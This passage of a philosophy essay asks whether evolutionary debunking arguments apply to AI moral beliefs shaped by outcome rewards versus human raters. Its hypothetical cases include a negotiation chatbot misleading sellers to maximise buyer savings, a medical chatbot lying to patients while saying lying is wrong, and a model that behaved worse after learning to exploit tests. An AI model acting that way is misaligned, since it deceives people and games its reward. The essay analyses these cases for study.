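Outcomes may carry some moral information, since cruelty hurts people and cheats lose partners once they get a bad reputation. A reward for causing less pain or keeping partners longer would therefore push an AI toward kindness and honesty. The Harvard University handout mentions a similar reply to Joyce, which holds that the same features of moral behavior that helped our ancestors reproduce also make it morally required.

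Koon rejects such replies in the human case because they rely on the moral beliefs in question. But people who assess an AI can rely on their own belief that pain is bad, so the reply is stronger in the AI case. An AI that learned to reduce patients' pain would have learned something morally right.

It would have learned this because somebody chose to reward pain relief. An outcome reward contains a moral judgment, but the developer makes that judgment in advance, about a measure, whereas a rater can judge each answer. Wrongs that don't affect the measure don't change the reward. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to negotiate purchases and rewards it for the buyer's savings. Misleading the seller would raise the reward, so the chatbot would learn to treat outsiders worse, as Street thinks our ancestors did. The company could subtract the seller's losses from the reward, but only after someone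 had realized that the seller matters.

### Stated views and conduct

A model's moral statements may also have little to do with how it acts. The model in *Shallow Beliefs* defended the idea that exploiting tests is compatible with good behavior, then behaved worse after it learned to exploit them. A debunking argument against a model's statements may therefore not apply to the values that guide its actions.

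An AI's stated moral views and its behavior need separate assessments, because training can affect one without the other. Raters who judge a model's written opinions mainly shape what it says, while outcome rewards mainly shape what it does. A medical chatbot rewarded for reducing patients' headache days might learn to lie to them but keep saying that lying to patients is wrong, because it learned to say this from human writing and no reward discouraged it.

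Koon allows that debunking may not work against moral beliefs that come from completely general-purpose learning. Learning from a huge range of human writing is at least close to that. If debunking fails here, the chatbot's statement would be about as trustworthy as the writing it learned from. The statement could then be decent evidence that lying to patients is wrong, even if it is a poor guide to whether the chatbot will lie to them.
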